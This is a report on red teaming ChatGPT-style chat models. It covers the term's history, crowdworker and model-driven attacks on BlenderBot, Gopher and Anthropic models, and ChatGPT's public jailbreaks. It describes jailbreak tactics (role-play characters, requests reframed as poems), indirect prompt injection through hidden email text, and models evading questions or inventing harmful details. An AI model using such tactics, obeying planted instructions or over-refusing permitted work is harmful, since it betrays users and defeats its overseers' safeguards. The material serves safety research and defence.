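# Red Teaming ChatGPT-Style Models for Robustness, Safety and Integrity

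## What red teaming a chat model means

Red teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws by taking an attacker's point of view. A chat model is a large language model trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. People or other models red team a chat model by sending it messages meant to elicit responses the developer does not want, such as help with a crime, a stranger's personal details or a made-up claim about a medicine. The developer then fixes the flaws it can and assesses the rest before deciding whether to release the model.

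### From war games to language models

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet adversary and a blue team defended. The colours may be older. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy.

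Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as real intruders would. AI developers followed much later. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, and that the team at first looked for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled the simpler machine-learning models of the time. In 2021, such teams still existed mostly inside large industry and government laboratories, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021).

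OpenAI later adopted the definition in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could support claims about their own systems. The report describes a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or piece of technology, often carried out by a dedicated team that thinks and works like an attacker. It recommended such exercises to address "unknown unknowns", the risks that developers fail to foresee in their own systems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes that model's tests and risks, repeats the definition but says that OpenAI used the term informally, because its testing also included searches for edge cases that need not involve an attacker. OpenAI was working towards clearer terms to avoid giving false assurance.

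A 2023 US executive order then defined AI red teaming more narrowly, as testing an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with its developers. Majumdar and colleagues object to this narrowing. Red teams in the older sense could assess a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly test something they have already built. The 2020 wording supports the objection, since it covers plans and organisations as well as technical systems.

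Red teaming a language model also produces different kinds of findings from conventional security testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a conventional security flaw is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. When a chat model gives a harmful answer, the tester often does not know why the message worked, how likely it is to work again, or which other messages would work too. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) nevertheless argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of security practice. On this view, security testers need to learn how models fail, and AI testers need to examine the ordinary software around the model more closely.

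### How a chat model is made, and why nobody can list its failures

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of internet text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If *p* is the probability the model gave that token, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The model's loss is the average of these errors. After this stage, the model will continue any kind of text, whether it is a recipe or a racist tirade.

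The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same message and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns from those choices to score answers, and the developer trains the chat model to give answers that score well. Between the two stages, many developers also train the model on example instructions and responses. The people who compare answers, called annotators, have limited say over the outcome. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences", but the managers and clients who commission the work often choose which values take priority.

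Neither stage gives the model a list of permitted answers. RLHF makes unwanted answers less probable but not impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work finding that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, some sufficiently long input will elicit it. The result doesn't establish how hard such an input would be to find, but it explains why Microsoft's testers regard such training as making attacks harder rather than ruling them out.

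*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model's loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add computing power, data and model size, but that particular abilities do not follow this curve. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. A dangerous skill could appear in the same way, with no warning from tests on a smaller model.

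Some of a chat model's abilities stay unknown after training until someone types an input that reveals them. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Testers can't try every input. A message of only 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10<sup>94</sup> forms. Most of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to check, and a conversation contains many messages. Testers therefore have to choose which inputs to try, and the quality of a red-team exercise depends on that choice.

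### The model and the system around it

People who use a chat product interact with a system, of which the model is only one part. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, define a system as one or more models joined to other components such as data inputs, software and interfaces. In a chat product, the other components may include filters that check users' messages and the model's answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account rules on who may use the product and when the company will cut off access.

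The distinction matters because a flaw in one part of a system may need a repair in another. Microsoft's red team examined an application that used generative AI to process video, and found that an outdated software component let an attacker reach resources inside the company's network. Further training of the model would not have helped, because the flaw was in the component, which the engineers updated and isolated. A filter may also catch an answer that the model should not have given. The severity of a mistake depends on how the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patients' medical records, where a mistake that is trivial in a story could be dangerous in a record. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or miss the risks of the finished product.

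### Robustness, safety and integrity

Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when inputs are unusual or hostile. For example, a model that declines a dangerous request in English should also decline it in Zulu. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) cites work in which GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, although the safety training had been in English only. The two findings are compatible because all four languages Microsoft tested have plenty of written text. The usual hostile input is a jailbreak, a user's message that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

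Safety is how well a model avoids causing or assisting harm, whether or not anyone is attacking it. For example, someone grieving for a relative may ask a chatbot for help and get advice that makes things worse. Microsoft's testers have played such users in long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it goes to an innocent user than when it goes to someone who worked to extract it, and they complain that most research considers only attackers.

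Integrity is the extent to which a system follows instructions only from those entitled to give them and resists being used for deception or abuse. Suppose an assistant summarises its owner's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to show a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in material the model reads competes with the user's request. It works because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process. Purpura and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for disguised instructions that users type themselves, and call the planted kind "indirect". It is useful to distinguish the email attack, whose victim is the user, from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

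The word "integrity" has two meanings here. In computer security it means resistance to tampering, as when the 2020 report discusses improving "security and system integrity". Companies that run social networks and marketplaces use it for their work against fraud, fake accounts and manipulation. Microsoft's red team tested a related risk by connecting a language model to speech software and showing that the combination could hold a spoken conversation aimed at defrauding the listener. This report uses both meanings because a chat model can be both the target of a deception and the means of one.

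A model can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. One that refused every request would be harmless but useless, and milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, sorted by theme 3,165 conversations that users of a real product had flagged for undesired behaviour. The theme labelled refusals and AI training held 347 of them, more than any other except advice and computer-related requests. The sorting does not show how many refusals were mistaken, but it does show that users notice them. Usefulness can also work against robustness. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. And the email assistant in the scammer's plot could pass on the link while being polite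 and inoffensive throughout.

### Kinds of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers can use it to compare different models or versions of the same model, but it only measures kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. In red teaming, testers adapt as they go, trying something else when the model refuses. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

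Red teaming results depend partly on who does the testing. A company's internal team can start early and see confidential material. External testers bring knowledge the company lacks, such as expertise in medicine or a region's politics. They are also independent, which Ahmad and colleagues say reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Exercises differ in how much of the model outsiders can access and at what stage of its development.

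People or software can write the attacks. People are inventive but expensive, and crowds of paid testers tend to reuse the same templates. In the usual automated set-up, one model writes an attack, the target answers, another model judges the answer, and the attacker uses each verdict to revise its next attempt. *GPT-Red* (2026) is a recent example built on self-play, in which models learn by competing with each other. Judging models are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine or weapons, where Microsoft's team has had to call in experts.

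Instructions to testers can be loose or specific. In exploratory testing, people look wherever they like. This suits a new model whose abilities nobody has mapped, but testers tend to drift towards familiar weaknesses and find the same ones repeatedly. In targeted testing, the organisers tell people what to test. In the *STAR* study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations under instructions that specified, for example, which rule to make the model break and how aggressively to push. A plot of the conversations by subject showed less clustering than in two earlier exercises. OpenAI asked for both kinds of testing in a single campaign for its *GPT-4o System Card*, in which testers explored what the new voice features could do and also tried to defeat the safeguards around them.

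### The cycle from attack to release

Red teamers start each round by choosing a target. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the real-world damage that could occur and working backwards to how an attacker might cause it. For the email assistant, the damage might be a stolen password, and the attack might be a test message containing a planted instruction.

The tester then records what happened. OpenAI usually asks for the full exchange, the category of problem, a risk level on a set scale and an explanation of how the tester chose that level. Someone must then judge whether the exchange counts as a failure under the developer's rules, which can take more than one reader. In the *STAR* study, a third person also judged the exchange when the first two disagreed sharply.

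The people who fix the problems are often not the red teamers who found them. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop ways to reduce them. For the email assistant, a product team could add software that cleans incoming text before the model reads it, or train the model to prioritize its user's instructions over anything in a message. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such measures reduce the risk without removing it, so the team should also ask whether the assistant needs access to private data at all.

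Developers retest a model after repairing it, because a repair may fail or cause new problems elsewhere. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4, retesting as it added each layer of safeguards. For GPT-4o, OpenAI also turned the risks its experts had found into structured measurements. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without this follow-through "performative".

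The last step is deciding whether to release the model, and the cycle can inform that decision without settling it. When testers found that certain visual substitutes got sexually explicit images past the defences of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, the company strengthened those defences before deploying the system. But OpenAI wrote that many risks remained in GPT-4 after its repairs, and that its expert testing was not comprehensive. A developer in that position has to decide whether the remaining failures are rare enough, or hard enough for an attacker to trigger, to release the model to the public.

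## Attacks on early chat models, 2020 to 2022

Researchers had been attacking chatbots in organised experiments for two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They could learn from the well-known failure of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. In the later experiments, researchers paid people to provoke chatbots so that developers could use the results to make the next version safer.

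### Provoking a chatbot to build a better filter

In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would mistake for harmless ones. The classifier was a model that labeled text as safe or unsafe. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of attack to the chatbot itself. Its main target was BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained largely on Reddit discussions.

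Workers had to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. Each conversation ran for 14 turns. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how much of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing filters caught easily, so the organisers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects. Workers also got better with practice, both within a conversation and from one task to the next. Xu and colleagues think workers improved within a conversation by finding the weak points of their particular bot.

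The exercise produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

The researchers trained a new classifier on the conversations and used it to filter both the user's messages and the chatbot's draft replies. If either looked unsafe, the system changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. In one test conversation, a person described going to the park to take people's belongings while they weren't looking. BlenderBot without a filter replied that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the version with the filter offered to talk about Cheetos.

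To compare systems, the researchers held back 180 attack conversations, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. Chatbots with no added protection gave acceptable replies only 53 to 62 per cent of the time. Filters helped BlenderBot a great deal:

| System | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| With a filter from the 2019 work | 78.2% |
| With a new filter, before adding the attack conversations | 87.2% |
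| With a new filter trained on the attack conversations as well | 94.4% |
| With that filter and another for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from using a good filter at all. Adding the attack conversations to the training data raised the score by about seven points, or 13 of the 180 replies. The test conversations came from the same exercise as the training conversations, so this filter had an advantage over the others, which had not been trained on attacks of that kind.

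The attack conversations improved the filter but left BlenderBot itself unchanged. In another experiment, the researchers tried to build safety into the bot by finding unsafe exchanges in its training data and replacing the replies with a change of subject. The best of these models gave acceptable replies 78.3 per cent of the time, well below what a separate filter achieved. But anyone who obtains a copy of the model can remove a separate filter.

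Xu and colleagues also tested whether safety measures made the bot dull. People showed no significant preference between BlenderBot with and without the attack-trained filter, which changed the subject in only 0.3 per cent of replies in ordinary chat. But they preferred the unfiltered bot by 63 to 37 when the researchers used only a filter that avoided politics, religion, medical advice and similar subjects.

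The researchers released the data with the published version of the study, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) used the 180 test conversations to examine other chatbots, and the organisers of a dialogue competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) were still using the data four years later. Other developers adopted similar tasks. For *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on its own dialogue model, Google asked crowdworkers to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn for five to ten exchanges.

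### Using one model to attack another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of human writers to attack a chatbot. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the chatbot was based on the same model. A classifier estimated the probability that each of the chatbot's answers was offensive. The researchers trained the classifier on the Facebook attack conversations, so the automated method still depended on earlier human work.

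They compared four ways of writing questions, starting with the simplest.

Using prompting alone, the researchers gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7 per cent) as offensive.

**Prompting with examples.** They then added five of the earlier questions to the prompt, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to *e*<sup>10*r*</sup>, where *r* is the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1. The new questions drew offensive answers more often and were about as varied as before.

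The researchers used supervised learning to train the attacking model on the questions that had drawn offensive answers. The success rate was similar to that of prompting with examples, but the questions the model generated were less varied.

The last method trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. For each question it wrote, the model received a reward of −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer was offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so training strongly favours questions whose answers the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive. Because such training can settle on a single question that always works, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour.

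Weakening that penalty made the attacker's questions more effective but less varied. With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40 per cent of questions drew an offensive answer, but 78 per cent contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which usually worked. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those the Facebook crowdworkers had written. Developers of later attackers trained by reinforcement learning had to deal with the same loss of variety.

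The 3.7 per cent figure is a rate for mostly innocent conversation openers, since only 2.3 per cent of the simplest method's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36 per cent of the crowdworkers'. It shows how often the chatbot went wrong with little provocation, but is much less informative about how it would respond to a determined attacker. The figure also depends on the classifier, which can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Perez and colleagues advised having people or other classifiers check the flagged answers when a classifier wrongly flags many of them.

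The method found problems that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive answers, 37 did not occur in the Facebook data. Some findings also suggested fixes. For example, the chatbot often told a joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, and a developer could delete those copies before training the next model.

For other harms, the researchers could replace the classifier with a simple rule. They searched the chatbot's answers for any run of 13 words copied from its training text and found 1,709 answers that contained one. In another test, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. 3,206 of the chatbot's answers included one, and 479 of the distinct numbers were in the training text. The chatbot sometimes directed people to a suicide helpline when nothing in the conversation called for it, or gave a hospital's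 number as its own.

The researchers also generated 4,000 whole conversations for each method, with up to eight messages from each side. These revealed a further weakness that testing single questions would not have revealed. When the attacking model was trying to provoke the chatbot, offensive answers tended to become more frequent as the conversation went on, and each one made another more likely.

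Perez and colleagues suggested several repairs, including better examples in the chatbot's instructions and training against the bad answers, but left that training to future work. In its announcement, DeepMind presented the method as one of many components that developers would need. The researchers also pointed out that outsiders could use the same technique. Developers have to defend against every attack, since an attacker needs only one success, but they can test first and run far more tests than an outside user is allowed.

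### Anthropic's 324 testers

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise that, unlike those two studies, tested a chatbot trained with human feedback to be both helpful and harmless. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described it in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* in August 2022. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, and collected 38,961 attacks.

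The organisers told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of possible topics, but left the choice of attack open. Before each attempt, the tester described the plan in a sentence or two. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the tester chose the more harmful one before continuing. This gave testers two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and it recorded which reply they judged worse. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

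The organisers assigned testers at random to one of 12 models without telling them which. Anthropic built four types of model, each in versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it produced replies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A general language model that read one sample conversation first | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model guided by 14 conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 |
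| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a second model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | The prompted model after further training to earn high scores from that second model | 7,871 |

The attacks are unevenly spread across the models because they served two purposes. The organisers aimed 17,739 attacks at the largest prompted model to collect the many comparisons they needed to train the model that scores replies. They used the rest to compare the different types of model.

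### How an attack becomes training data

A preference model scores the replies. It reads a conversation and gives the latest reply a score, which is higher for less harmful replies. It learns to score only from pairs of replies in which a tester has marked one as more harmful.

Suppose the preference model gives the better reply a score of *a* and the worse one a score of *b*. The usual way to turn the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the better reply is

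*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

If the scores are 2 and 1, *p* is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73 per cent chance to the choice the tester made. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap between them matters. With equal scores, *p* would be 0.5.

The error for that pair, called the preference loss, is −log *p*, the same measure that developers use when training a model to predict the next word. It is about 0.31 in the example. If the model had scored the replies the wrong way round, *p* would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training widens the gap in the right direction, with a push proportional to 1 − *p*, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes it much more than one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. After thousands of pairs, the preference model can score replies that no tester has seen.

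Anthropic used those scores in two ways. One was rejection sampling, which leaves the chat model unchanged and selects among its replies. Anthropic's testers saw the best two of 16 replies, whereas a product would show only the top one. If half of a model's replies to some message were harmful, and the replies were independent, the chance that all 16 were harmful would be 1 in 65,536. Actual protection is weaker because replies to the same message tend to resemble each other and the preference model makes mistakes.

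RLHF uses the scores to train the chat model itself. This training happens once, and afterward the model needs to write only one reply to each message. Rejection sampling needs no such training but requires more computation for every answer. Ganguli and colleagues expected the two methods to behave similarly because both optimize for high scores from the same kind of judge.

### Which models resisted attack

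The researchers measured an attack's success by the tester's own rating and by the lowest score the preference model gave any of the assistant's replies in the conversation. They used the lowest score so that a single bad reply would count even if the rest were harmless. Across all the models, testers considered about 35 per cent of their attacks successful.

Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters their preference-model scores matched those of rejection sampling models. The other three model types showed no clear change with size. The prompted models were hardly safer than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers because the same prompts had worked well on fixed tests of toxic language. A person who adapts to each reply is probably a harder test than a fixed list of inputs.

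The finding that RLHF models grow more robust with size appears in the preference model's scores but not in the testers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The RLHF models had also been trained to raise those same scores, so a larger model may have become better at earning them without becoming safer to the same extent. The two measures generally agreed, since conversations that testers rated as successful attacks tended to get worse scores, but there was wide variation. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and it covers only three sizes of one company's 2022 models.

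The main patterns remained after Ganguli and colleagues adjusted statistically for each tester's ability, how harmful the stated plan was and the recruitment platform. Even the model types that were safest on average sometimes gave very harmful replies. In one conversation, an RLHF model went along with a harmful request, inventing some of the information, before it finally refused.

### Harmless by being evasive

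Rejection sampling owed part of its success to evasion. Ganguli and colleagues read the replies and judged that these models tended to be harmless by avoiding the question, though they did not measure how often. Selecting replies by their preference-model score makes this likely if evasive replies score highly. If a model gives an evasive reply one time in ten, sixteen independent attempts will include at least one about 81 per cent of the time, and that reply will tend to be selected.

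*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, traces the preference for evasion to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful messages. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. This was correct behaviour by the preference model's standard, since comparing two replies only for harmfulness does not penalise an unhelpful one.

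Anthropic had tried to prevent this by also collecting conversations in which people asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that these choices made the conversations better, while testers in the attack conversations chose the more harmful reply, which made those conversations worse. Anthropic had testers do this so that they could fully exploit a weakness once they found it. The company came to believe that the difference between the two collections had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and it recommended that others mostly have people choose the better reply.

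Using red teaming to find a model's worst behavior conflicts with using it to collect training data. An attacker looking for the worst behavior should keep pursuing the model's bad replies. But training a model to handle hostile users requires examples of conversations that go well after a hostile message, and an attacker who always picks the worse reply produces few of those.

*Constitutional AI* aimed instead for an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but would engage with the user and explain why. One reason it gave was that developers wanted to train much more heavily on automated attacks, and more of that training would only make an evasive model refuse more often.

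Later developers repeated the process as their models changed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gathered new attacks before the second and third rounds of training. One kind of failure it found was an answer that gave harmful information while criticising it. The paper describes this as a halfway stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless.

### Who attacked, and who judged the results

About 50 of Anthropic's 324 testers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what a small group thought to try. Testers also chose how much effort to put in, and Mechanical Turk's payment of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations rewarded speed. Some testers reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a group, changing only the group and the word's first letter.

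People also disagreed about what counted as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, using the testers' scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than chance. Among the three reviewers and the original tester, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when the original tester was also left out. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means they agree about 78 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement poor to fair. A small difference in success rates between two models could easily come from who rated the attacks.

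The reviewers also labelled the attacks by subject. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects. Among the five most common, attacks seeking help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying or cheating, succeeded most often. Such requests may be harder for a model to recognise than open abuse.

Anthropic warned the people reading this material about its content, encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. In 49 short surveys, fifteen reviewers reported low levels of distress. Anthropic then removed possible personal details from the attacks and released them publicly so that others could study them and build filters. It acknowledged that someone could use the data to train a harmful model, and that it had no shared standard to follow when deciding to release it.

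The collection had large gaps, some of which Anthropic knew about. Testers asked for instructions for making bombs and drugs, but nobody had established whether they knew enough chemistry to tell a working answer from a useless one. The models had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attack that asked for malicious code. Anthropic's staff had found in informal tests that the RLHF model would produce offensive and harmful text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the 38,961 attacks the company released included none of this kind.

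## ChatGPT tested in public, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and published a blog post inviting users to report the model's failures (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI published no system card with the model, and the post does not mention red teaming. Most of the public evidence about testing before release comes from later interviews with ChatGPT's makers.

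### What OpenAI tested before release

ChatGPT used little new technology. OpenAI started from GPT-3.5, a family of language models that finished training in early 2022, and used almost the same training method as for InstructGPT, its earlier model for following instructions. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's training data, converted to dialogue, and then had trainers rank alternative replies for RLHF. It also added a filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

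OpenAI wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its code-writing model, had informed ChatGPT's safety measures. Its only example was that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers, but it gave no figures.

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, recalled that everybody at the company tried to break the model, that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users had early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the testers found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced.

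OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said the team's biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. InstructGPT and similar models were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT would be ready for release if it improved on them in factual accuracy and other safety issues. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe, and OpenAI released it.

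The older models mostly reached software developers, while anyone with a browser could open ChatGPT. OpenAI underestimated how many people would use it. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). Some who did notice bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Estimates for the end of January 2023 range from more than 30 million, in Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, to 100 million, in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

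OpenAI did not publish how many people red-teamed ChatGPT, which outside groups took part, what attacks they tried, how often those attacks worked or what the company repaired as a result. Leike and his colleagues were describing their own product three months after its launch, in an interview edited for length. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, criticised the company for releasing the model without any technical documentation, and noted that an earlier paper had sketched the RLHF method but without the data. Outsiders therefore have to take the developers' word that red teaming took place, and cannot judge how good it was. Anthropic, by contrast, had described its own exercise in detail three months before the launch and released the attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 more formally. By the end of 2022 it had hired about 50 academics and experts to attack that model,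 according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023).

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI called the launch a step in "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases an unfinished system, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next, more capable release. The company hoped users would reveal problems it did not know about. It put a feedback form in the chat window and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best reports, an idea based partly on the rewards software companies pay people who report security flaws. It was especially interested in harmful answers that people might get without trying to provoke them.

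The argument rests on how hard it is to find rare failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. If each conversation fails with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a failure occurs about once in 100,000 conversations, a team that holds 5,000 test conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. In a million conversations, it is almost certain to occur. Members of the public also bring purposes, languages and beliefs that a company's staff may not share. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and thought OpenAI could have made better choices when it collected the training data.

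By the same calculation, the failure would occur about ten times in a million conversations, each time to a member of the public who had not signed up as a tester. If the failure is a convincing message that a fraudster sends to somebody else, the victim may not be a user at all. Liesenfeld and colleagues object that users work for free for a company that keeps its data and methods secret. They also find it hard to take seriously OpenAI's claim that safety justifies secrecy while its public models are already causing harm.

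Public use is also an unreliable way to detect some failures. People notice an insult, but they may not recognise a false answer if they don't know the correct one. Invented facts, the makers' main worry, are among the failures that users are least able to report.

OpenAI's case is much weaker for failures it knew about than for those nobody could have foreseen. Leike and Agarwal both said that OpenAI knew before the launch that people could jailbreak the model. Agarwal said the model's popularity had made many known issues critical. The company had judged that the harm from these issues would be tolerable in a research preview, but it was expecting far fewer users at the time. Leike accepted that developers should deal in advance with the problems they anticipate. But he thought it very difficult to predict which ones would matter in practice, so OpenAI put much of its effort into monitoring.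 Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could at least change it without asking users to install anything.

### Jailbreaks and patches

*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported at the time that AI practitioners began posting their attempts to break ChatGPT within days of its release. In many of the successful attempts, the user either asked for forbidden material in another form, such as a song or a poem, or told the model to play a character who behaved worse than it normally would. ChatGPT's users produced many of these role-play attacks, which were missing from Anthropic's collection.

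In the weeks after launch, OpenAI's staff reviewed the worst ChatGPT outputs they could find, including offensive songs and code for stealing credit card numbers, and discussed how to fix each one. Some had spread on Twitter, and people had reported others privately. The company added the jailbreaks it found to its training data, to teach a later version to refuse them, and to its tests, to check whether the fix had worked.

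OpenAI also used adversarial training, adding successful attacks written by another chatbot to the training data. DeepMind's researchers had left this step to future work. By March 2023 OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Leike was optimistic that adversarial training would make jailbreaking much harder, but did not know whether the problem would ever go away entirely.

Agarwal said in the same interview that users had to resort to convoluted methods to get something bad out of the model, and that it was quite easy to write a message that got round a refusal. Both can be true, because once one person works out a convoluted method, thousands of others can copy it. The time between a jailbreak's discovery and its repair is therefore important, but OpenAI did not publish those times.

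### Four themes from 305,701 tweets

The public attacks also gave outside researchers something to study. Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, collected 305,701 tweets about ChatGPT from December 2022 and classified the concerns in them by hand. They arrived at four themes:

- bias, including stereotypes and poorer service in some languages
- robustness, including jailbreaks and leaks of private data
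- reliability, meaning false or outdated information
- toxicity, meaning offensive or pornographic content

The researchers sorted the tweets with an existing list of language-model risks in mind, so the themes are not purely the users' own. They left the details of the labelling to a later report. Because they did not give the number of tweets under each theme, the study does not show which problems worried people most.

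For each theme, they ran ChatGPT on published benchmarks and then tried small case studies of their own, based on user reports. The two approaches gave very different results.

| Theme | A benchmark result | A case-study result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 90.4% correct on questions designed to expose social stereotypes | 87% of programs biased, and 31% after a request to remove the bias |
| Robustness | Accuracy fell by 0.7% at most when the researchers altered the text | 95 of 98 refused requests answered after a jailbreak |
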